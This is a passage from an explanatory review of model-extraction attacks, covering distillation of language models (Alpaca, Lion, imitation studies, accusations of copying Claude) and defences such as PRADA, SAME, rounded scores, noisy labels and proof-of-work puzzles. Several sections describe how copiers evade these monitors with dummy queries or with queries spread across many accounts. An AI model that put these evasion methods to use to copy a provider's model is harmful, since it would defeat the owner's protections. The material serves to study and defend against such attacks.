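2. Ask the model whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. Ask the model for an example input and its answer. For classification tasks, ask for the answer first and then for an input that fits it.
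4. Discard faulty or repetitive results and add the rest to the pool.

Asking the model for the answer first keeps the examples balanced. When it wrote the sentences first for a grammar-checking task, they were usually correct, so most examples would have had the same answer.

The filter for near-duplicates uses *ROUGE-L*, a measure of shared wording. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. If that series has L words and the texts have m and n words, the usual score is

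2L / (m + n)

A new instruction enters the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there. "Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a short story about the sea" share six of their seven words, which gives 12/14, or 0.86, so the filter rejects the second. "Write a poem in praise of the ocean" shares four words with the first, which gives 8/15, or 0.53, so it passes even though it asks for almost the same thing.

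The loop produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for each seed. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% had a correct answer. Training on this data nevertheless raised GPT-3's score on a set of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of a model that OpenAI had trained on human-written examples. Presumably even the wrong answers taught GPT-3 what a response to an instruction looks like.

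More data helped less and less, and the improvement in human ratings almost stopped after 16,000 instructions. Replacing the answers with those of a better OpenAI model improved the result by another 10%, so by then the quality of the answers mattered more than the number of prompts. That experiment was also distillation in the sense relevant to model stealing, since GPT-3 was trained on a stronger model's answers.

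### Alpaca

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford used a simplified version of this recipe for *Alpaca*. They gave the same 175 seeds to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which wrote both the new instructions and the answers. Generating the 52,000 examples cost less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them took three hours and cost less than $100.

In a blind comparison, Alpaca's answer won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89 times. The five student authors were the judges, and the tasks included writing emails and social media posts, for which a fluent answer is often good enough. Taori and colleagues warned that the test was limited and that Alpaca often stated falsehoods, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. They released Alpaca for academic use only, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' answers to develop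 competing models.

### Prompts the substitute answers badly

Alpaca's prompts were fixed before training began, so they could not target the substitute's weaknesses. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Lion*, added this feedback. Their target was ChatGPT, and they started with LLaMA models and Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. Each of three rounds had four steps:

1. Fine-tune the substitute on the target's answers to the newest prompts.
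2. Collect both models' answers to every prompt so far, and ask the target to score them for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail.
3. Mark a prompt as hard if the target's answer scores at least one point more than the substitute's.
4. Ask the target to write 6,000 new prompts. Half resemble randomly chosen hard prompts in subject and type of task, and half are unusual variations on easy ones.

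Language models acting as judges can score an answer higher because of its position, so the target scored each pair of answers twice, reversing their order the second time. If the target's answer gets 9 and then 8, and the substitute's gets 7 and then 8, their averages are 8.5 and 7.5, and the prompt counts as hard.

The final training set had 70,000 examples, but producing it took about 450,000 requests and cost nearly $900. If every prompt was scored twice in all three rounds, scoring would account for about 350,000 of those requests. Most of the queries would then have been used to choose what to ask next, much as MAZE uses most of its queries to estimate gradients.

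Like MAZE and DFME, Lion searches for queries on which the target and substitute disagree. But it can't estimate gradients as they do, because a prompt can't change by a tiny amount and the answer is a sequence of words, not a list of scores. Lion generates more prompts like the ones that have already produced disagreement, so it could easily miss a weakness that none of the collected prompts reveals.

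Lion also defines disagreement differently, looking for prompts on which the substitute's response is *worse* than the target's. Two classifiers that assign different labels count as disagreeing, but if two language models recommend different novels and give equally good reasons, Lion's judge would score a tie. This criterion suits a copier who wants a capable model more than one who wants to reproduce the target's habits and mistakes.

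Hard prompts improved the smaller Lion model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The model scored 24.3% when all the new prompts were variations on easy ones and 32.0% with an even mix of easy and hard prompts. The score fell slightly to 30.8% with only hard prompts, perhaps because they were less varied.

The table compares the larger Lion model with ChatGPT and with Vicuna, another LLaMA model trained to imitate ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged the open-ended answers, and the other two tests are multiple choice.

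| Test | Vicuna-13B | Lion-13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions, quality relative to ChatGPT (%) | 92.6 | 98.4 | 100 |
| AGIEval exam questions, accuracy (%) | 29.3 | 34.2 | 47.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy (%) | 23.3 | 36.2 | 48.9 |

Lion seems almost equal to ChatGPT, except on questions with right and wrong answers. Some of its lead over Vicuna may come from formatting, because the scoring used only the first capital letter in each response. Vicuna got 1.2% on a task with seven options, where guessing would give about 14%, so it probably wasn't stating its choice in the expected form.

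### Style mistaken for ability

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) investigated this gap between impressive answers and weak test results in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Most of the data was wide-ranging ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. For a narrower test, they started with ten factual questions with answers and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 similar ones.

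About 70 crowd workers compared the broad imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But training on the broad imitation data did not improve the original LLaMA models' scores on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, and sometimes lowered them.

The researchers then measured style. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit.

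| Similarity to ChatGPT's answers | LLaMA | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The imitation models had learned to sound like ChatGPT. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT was mostly right and the imitation model was completely wrong. A crowd worker without specialist knowledge could easily miss the errors, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same bias.

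The narrow data did much better. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

| Model | No imitation | Broad conversations | 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

With 6,000 constructed questions, the larger model closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying one skill is feasible but that copying everything would take an enormous and varied data set. They think fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

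The format of the answers may exaggerate the contrast. This test requires an exact match, and the constructed questions had answers of a few words, while the conversations trained the model to write at length. A paragraph that contains the right name gets no credit, so the fall from 20 to 15 doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost any knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge a tension between conversational training and these tests. They did not choose prompts actively, as Lion does, but Lion's scores on the reasoning tests still reached only about three quarters of ChatGPT's.

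### Reasoning traces and stronger base models

The base models in these experiments were weak by today's standards, and Gudibande and colleagues found that a better base model helped far more than extra imitation data. A copier who starts with a strong model therefore needs less from the target. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described distillation as routine among major AI companies and cited Google's Gemini Flash models, which Google distils from larger Gemini models. But Google has full access to the larger models, so its success doesn't show how well an outsider could do with text answers alone.

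The answers can also contain more information than they did in 2023. Many newer models write out a *reasoning trace*, a record of their working, before they respond. If the prompt is 17 × 24, the answer "408" gives the substitute one number to imitate. A trace that shows 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and their sum also gives it a method that works for other numbers. Gudibande and colleagues' tests did not isolate the effect of such traces, so their pessimism about copying reasoning may not apply to a strong base model trained on them.

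### What developers report

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities on a large scale. Anthropic followed this in September with a section of *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), named seven: Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The table gives some of Anthropic's figures, using Infobae's report for those from September.

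| Company | Statement | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | September | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | September | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | September | over 3.4 million, June and July |

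Anthropic's figure for Alibaba had grown quickly. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic told US senators in June of nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The two figures cover overlapping periods, so either the traffic rose sharply or Anthropic later attributed more of it to Alibaba.

The uses Anthropic described in February resemble the published methods. Anthropic said the companies wanted answers to train on directly, as in Alpaca, or large numbers of new tasks for *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model to favour its higher-scoring attempts at a task. DeepSeek's prompts also had Claude grade answers, much as Lion uses its target as a judge. The queries mainly covered reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. But not all the alleged queries were synthetic. According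 to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude.

Anthropic has an interest in these claims because it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argues that the copying strengthens the case for them. It said it had identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, in some cases with corroboration from industry partners, but the February post doesn't include the records. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the resulting models improved. Measuring that would require comparing models trained with and without Claude's answers. The alleged 151 million exchanges, about 2,900 times the size of Alpaca's training set, are at least consistent with Gudibande and colleagues' view that broad copying takes a huge amount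 of data.

Anthropic also warned that models copied this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Gudibande and colleagues had found that their imitation models became less toxic as they learned ChatGPT's way of declining requests. Both could be right, because ordinary conversations include refusals, but someone who collects only programming and reasoning answers would get few of them.

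The US government has made similar accusations. A White House memo in April alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns by mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. Five of the six companies are also on Anthropic's list. The advisory supports Anthropic's account, but it is independent evidence only to the extent that the agencies did not rely on information from the AI companies.

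The Chinese government called the allegations "unfounded accusations" and said that distillation is common across the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. American developers also train on other companies' outputs. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the US company Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

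## Detecting synthetic queries and limiting the answers

The owner of a model can try to recognise a copier's queries and block them, or can make the answers less useful or more expensive. Synthetic queries are good candidates for detection because the rule that produces them often leaves a pattern. But a detector has to separate copiers from honest customers, and changes to the answers usually affect both groups.

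### Distances between queries

Juuti and colleagues built a detector, PRADA, that looks for a pattern in the distances between a customer's queries. Jacobian augmentation changes every pixel by the same amount. If all 784 pixels of a digit change by 0.1, the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one is 0.1 × √784, or 2.8, whichever digit it is. The distances between an honest customer's images vary and roughly follow a bell curve, while a copier's cluster around a few values.

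PRADA keeps a record for each customer and handles every query in four steps:

1. Get the target's label for the query, then measure the distance to the nearest stored query with the same label.
2. Add this distance to the customer's list.
3. Store the query for later comparisons, unless it is unusually close to one already stored.
4. Once the list has more than 100 distances, leave out the extreme ones and test whether the rest follow a bell curve.

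The last step uses the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a number between 0 and 1, with lower numbers meaning a worse fit. PRADA raises an alarm when the number falls below a threshold the owner chooses. A higher threshold flags more copiers but also more honest customers.

Juuti and colleagues tested the alarm on four copying methods and 30 simulated honest customers, who each sent 6,000 images. The table shows how many queries each copying method had sent when the alarm went off. A block of 50 honest queries counts as a false alarm if the alarm went off at least once during it.

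| Target and threshold | False alarms | Jacobian augmentation | Large random-target steps | Colour shifts | Line-search retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 120 | 130 | not tested | 5,560 |
| Signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 430 | missed | 550 | 5,020 |
| Signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 | missed | 480 | 5,020 |
| Signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 440 or fewer | 440 | 440 | 5,020 |

Attackers who expanded a seed set began with 100 real digits or 430 real signs, so most alarms came soon after the first synthetic queries. That may be too late for digits, because the seeds alone had already given 82.9% agreement. Line-search retraining began with 5,000 random images, which raised no alarm.

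At the two lower thresholds, PRADA missed its own paper's best attack on the traffic-sign model, because the attack's large steps happened to produce distances between queries like those between real photographs. The 0.94 threshold caught the attack, but also raised many false alarms in a test that imitated a car photographing the same sign repeatedly as it approached. The 0.1% false-alarm rate in the table excludes that test.

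A copier who knows about PRADA can also send dummy queries to make the distances between queries fit a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes three to ten dummies for each useful query. Hiding 1,600 Jacobian queries on digits took 14,274 dummies, and the whole set would have cost about $8 at Google's 2016 minimum price. The true number of dummies could be higher, because they chose suitable distances without making images that produced them. They tried to make such images from random noise but failed.

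Another detector, described in *Fraternal Twins* (2017), flags queries close to a decision tree's thresholds, where many line-search queries fall, and could block path-finding near the start. The paper also considers a copier who sends 40 cover queries for each useful one, which makes a copy 41 times as expensive. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tracked each customer's queries in the compressed representation of a neural network. They report that their monitor, VarDetect, caught even copiers who knew about it.

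### Judging one query at a time

A detector that judges each query separately doesn't need customer records. *SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a *masked autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild images with missing parts. The network is trained on the target's training data, so it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

This works poorly on a slightly altered seed, which still looks like a real image. Xie and colleagues therefore trained an auxiliary model to match the target's predictions when given rebuilt images. Rebuilding tends to remove a copier's perturbation, so the two models then disagree. The suspicion score combines both signs:

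S(x) = α‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − α)‖T(x) − A(x̂)‖²

Here x̂ is the rebuilt image, T the target, A the auxiliary model, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose a copier has altered a 3 until the target assigns it probabilities of 0.55 for "3" and 0.45 for "8". If the auxiliary model assigns the rebuilt image 0.95 and 0.05, the second part is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 before weighting. For an ordinary 3, this part would be close to zero.

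The table shows the percentage of honest queries that SAME flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the copier's.

| Copier's queries | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian augmentation from 200 seeds | 27.4 | 56.7 |
| Images from a similar collection | 1.3 | 44.0 |
| DFME's generated images | 0.0 | 12.5 |

SAME clearly improves on two rival detectors, which flagged 80% and 85% of honest queries in the Jacobian test on digits. It also leaves the target model unchanged, while both rivals retrain it. But on CIFAR-10 photographs, SAME flags more than half of honest queries, and a service could hardly block that many. If 1% of 100,000 CIFAR-10 queries came from a Jacobian copier, SAME would catch 950 of the 1,000 and wrongly flag about 56,000 others. These figures come from Xie and colleagues' table, but their text gives better CIFAR-10 results.

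### Queries spread over many accounts

PRADA doesn't test a customer until the list of distances passes 100, so a copier with 1,000 accounts could send about 100,000 queries without being tested. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. In *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), PRADA worked when the copier used one client, but its detection rate fell to zero when the copier divided the queries among many.

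Pooling everyone's queries can cause many false alarms. In one of the same study's tests, only about 1% of what a pooled version of PRADA flagged belonged to the attack. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns that a shared log could also leak private information. If an alarm depends on similar earlier queries, a customer could send an image and learn from the response whether someone else had sent one like it.

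A service can also look for accounts that behave alike. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) estimated how much of a decision tree several customers could have copied together. After 1,000 queries each, one customer had copied 28% of the tree, three had copied 51% and five had copied 69%. *FDINet* (2023) compares two customers at a time, testing whether their queries distort the target's internal features in the same way. A service with 10,000 customers has about 50 million pairs to compare, so an error rate of one in 100,000 would still mean about 500 mistakes.

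Honest customers can behave alike too, for example when they use the same app. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) notes that most deployed defences still analyse one account at a time. It studies pooled traffic in which as few as 0.5% of accounts belong to the copier, and measures how much avoiding detection hinders the copier.

Detectors such as SAME still work when an attacker splits queries across accounts, because the sender's identity doesn't affect the score. *FlowGuard* also ignores identity, rejecting queries that are improbable under a model of normal data, and tests this method against attacks spread over 100 clients. The drawback is that an honest customer with unusual data looks suspicious on every query, however long the account has behaved normally.

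### Rounding the scores

An owner who can't tell which user is copying the model can give everyone less information. Returning only labels means that copying many models takes 20 to 100 times as many queries, but some customers need confidence scores. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding the scores as a compromise.

For softmax models, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on equation solving. Two or three decimals made the copies less accurate, but they were still much better than copies made from labels alone.

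The earlier logistic example suggests why. Its three scores become 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38 when rounded to two decimals. Solving with these scores gives weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49, instead of 2, −1 and 0.5. All three shrink by about 2%, so the boundary hardly moves. Rounding distorts extreme scores more. A score of 0.9996 becomes 1.00, whose logit is infinite, so the copier has to choose a different input.

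Path-finding uses the scores to recognise a tree's leaves, so rounding matters when it makes two leaves look the same. Scores of 0.84712 and 0.84688 are different at four decimals but both become 0.847 at three. Tramèr and colleagues got different results for different trees:

- Regression trees were unaffected, because each leaf already had its own numerical prediction. Rounding the predictions themselves might work but would make them less useful.
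- The classification trees for tax records and email importance resisted rounding until only two decimals were left.
- For the other classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack.

Rounding confidence scores is easy to implement and probably harmless to most customers, so it makes sense for classification trees. It offers little protection to logistic models, and none against an attacker who uses only the predicted labels.

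### Labels that are sometimes wrong

The owner can also return wrong labels on purpose. If a two-class service flips each label with probability 0.4, a copier who sends the same query 101 times and takes the majority answer will be right about 98% of the time. If the service stores its answers and reuses them for repeated queries, the copier can sometimes send different inputs with the same true label instead. For example, doubling every feature leaves the true label unchanged for a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin.

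Chandrasekaran and colleagues avoided most of this repetition by using Chen and colleagues' method, which tolerates such noise. Copying the digit halfspace with 64 features took 36,546 queries at this noise level, or $3.65 at Amazon's price. Without noise, another method had needed 900 queries and $0.09. Even after this fortyfold increase, the price won't deter many copiers, and honest customers would get the wrong answer 40% of the time. At a flip rate of one half, the labels would carry no information.

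Adding noise where copiers send their queries makes more sense. An earlier defence by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues keeps a distribution of accurate linear models and draws a new one for each query. The models' weights point in similar directions, for example at angles between 51° and 55°, so the models agree on inputs far from the boundary and honest customers rarely notice a difference. Close to the boundary the models disagree, so the label is nearly random. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' tests, the copying method's queries got the wrong label about half the time, and majority voting no longer helped.

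They defeated this defence with *passive learning*, in which the copier draws inputs at random instead of searching for the boundary. The copier adds up the inputs labelled positive, subtracts those labelled negative, and uses the direction of the result as the copy's weights. This works because positive inputs tend to point the same way as the original model's weights and negative ones the opposite way, while differences in other directions cancel out. Few random inputs fall in the noisy region near the boundary, so the noise has little effect on the result.

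Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that there may be "no free lunch", because an owner might have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent copying. Their copier needed at most 10,000 queries, or $1, to reach an error of about 0.1, meaning it disagreed with the target on about 3% of evenly spread inputs. An error of 0.001 took about 10 million queries, or $1,000. Each tenfold reduction in error takes about 100 times as many queries, so matching the precision of the $0.09 copy would cost around $100,000.

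The defence therefore doesn't stop someone from making a decent copy, but it makes a very precise one much harder to obtain. It also affects honest customers unevenly. For example, a loan applicant close to the boundary could be refused in the morning and approved that afternoon.

*Model Privacy* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about noise, finding that even vanishingly small noise can hinder copying while keeping the service useful. Its theory allows the errors in different answers to depend on one another, so they need not cancel out when a copier averages many answers. Part of the analysis assumes that the owner knows which learning algorithm the copier uses, which few owners would.

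### Paying with computing time

Dziedzic and colleagues kept the answers accurate but made them slower to get. Before the service releases a prediction, the customer's computer has to solve a puzzle (a *proof of work*). The computer must find text that, when added to a message from the service and put through a scrambling function, gives a result starting with a certain number of zero bits. The only practical way to find it is trial and error, which takes 2^k attempts on average for k zeros. Each extra zero doubles the work, but the service can check the solution in one step.

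The difficulty depends on how much the customer's queries reveal. To estimate this, the owner trains 50 or 250 separate models on parts of the training data and combines their votes on each query. A query on which the models disagree gets a higher score. The service adds up each customer's scores and compares the total with that of a typical honest customer after the same number of queries. The required computing time grows exponentially with the difference.

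This way of measuring cost comes from *differential privacy*, a set of methods for limiting what a model's answers reveal about individual training records. Training a model with differential privacy would not prevent copying. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a logistic model whose weights are all set to zero, regardless of the training data, reveals nothing about that data but is trivial to copy.

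The table shows how many times longer each set of queries took with the puzzles than without them, calculated from Dziedzic and colleagues' timings.

| Queries | Digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer with real images | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Jacobian augmentation from 150 seeds | 1.2 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Photographs from other collections | 289 | 40 | 161 |
| DFME's generated images | 19 | 5 | 9 |

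Dziedzic and colleagues allowed honest customers' waiting time to double, but it rose by less than a quarter in their tests. However, they simulated these customers with images like the target model's training data. A hospital whose scanner produces slightly different images might have to solve puzzles as hard as those given to someone copying the model.

Jacobian queries stay close to real images, so on digits and CIFAR-10 they take little more time than legitimate ones. The puzzles also did little to slow the attack that produced the most accurate CIFAR-10 copy, raising its query time from 132 to 163 seconds. That attack queried the model with 8,000 real images of the right kind and trained the copy on another 8,000 unlabelled ones as well.

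Copiers may tolerate even the largest slowdowns. One copier sent 30,000 photographs from CIFAR-100 and got a CIFAR-10 classifier with 87.8% accuracy. The puzzles raised the time from about eight minutes to 24 hours, but several computers could share the work. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the puzzle difficulty separately for each query to counter copiers who use many accounts, but leave this for future work.

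### Which queries each defence stops

PRADA works best against seed expansion, where SAME and proof of work are weakest. It catches most seed expansion quickly because it compares the altered images with their originals. The other two defences don't make that comparison, and the altered images mostly pass as plausible digits and photographs. Generated images such as DFME's are much easier for SAME to recognise and require more computation from the attacker under proof of work. An owner could combine the defences, and Xie and colleagues tested using SAME to decide which users get a puzzle.

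All three have trouble with a copier who has enough realistic images. Dziedzic and colleagues note that PRADA doesn't generalise to attacks that use only natural data, and in their tests, querying with real images required almost no extra work. *MISLEADER* (2025) says that most earlier defences assume the copier's queries look unlike normal inputs. It drops this assumption and answers with an ensemble of models designed to be harder to copy.

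Simple models are also difficult to protect because an attacker can copy them with very few queries. Equation solving can copy a logistic model before PRADA begins testing. Returning only labels is more useful for these models, and adding noise near the decision boundary can disrupt the line searches an attacker might then use.

Newer tests go beyond images, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Dagger* (2026) copies graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them, and found PRADA ineffective. It inferred this because the defended model's answers completely matched the original's, as they would if PRADA had raised no alarm. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes work on defences as fragmented, which makes results on different models and data hard to compare.

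*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) uses a common test for language models to compare PRADA and two other detectors with defences that rewrite the target's answers to make them less useful for training. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that PRADA can measure distances between prompts. The researchers set each detector's threshold on honest traffic before any attack begins, so they can't tune it to the attacks. But the copier gets only 1,000 queries, compared with the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca or the millions of exchanges that Anthropic alleges.
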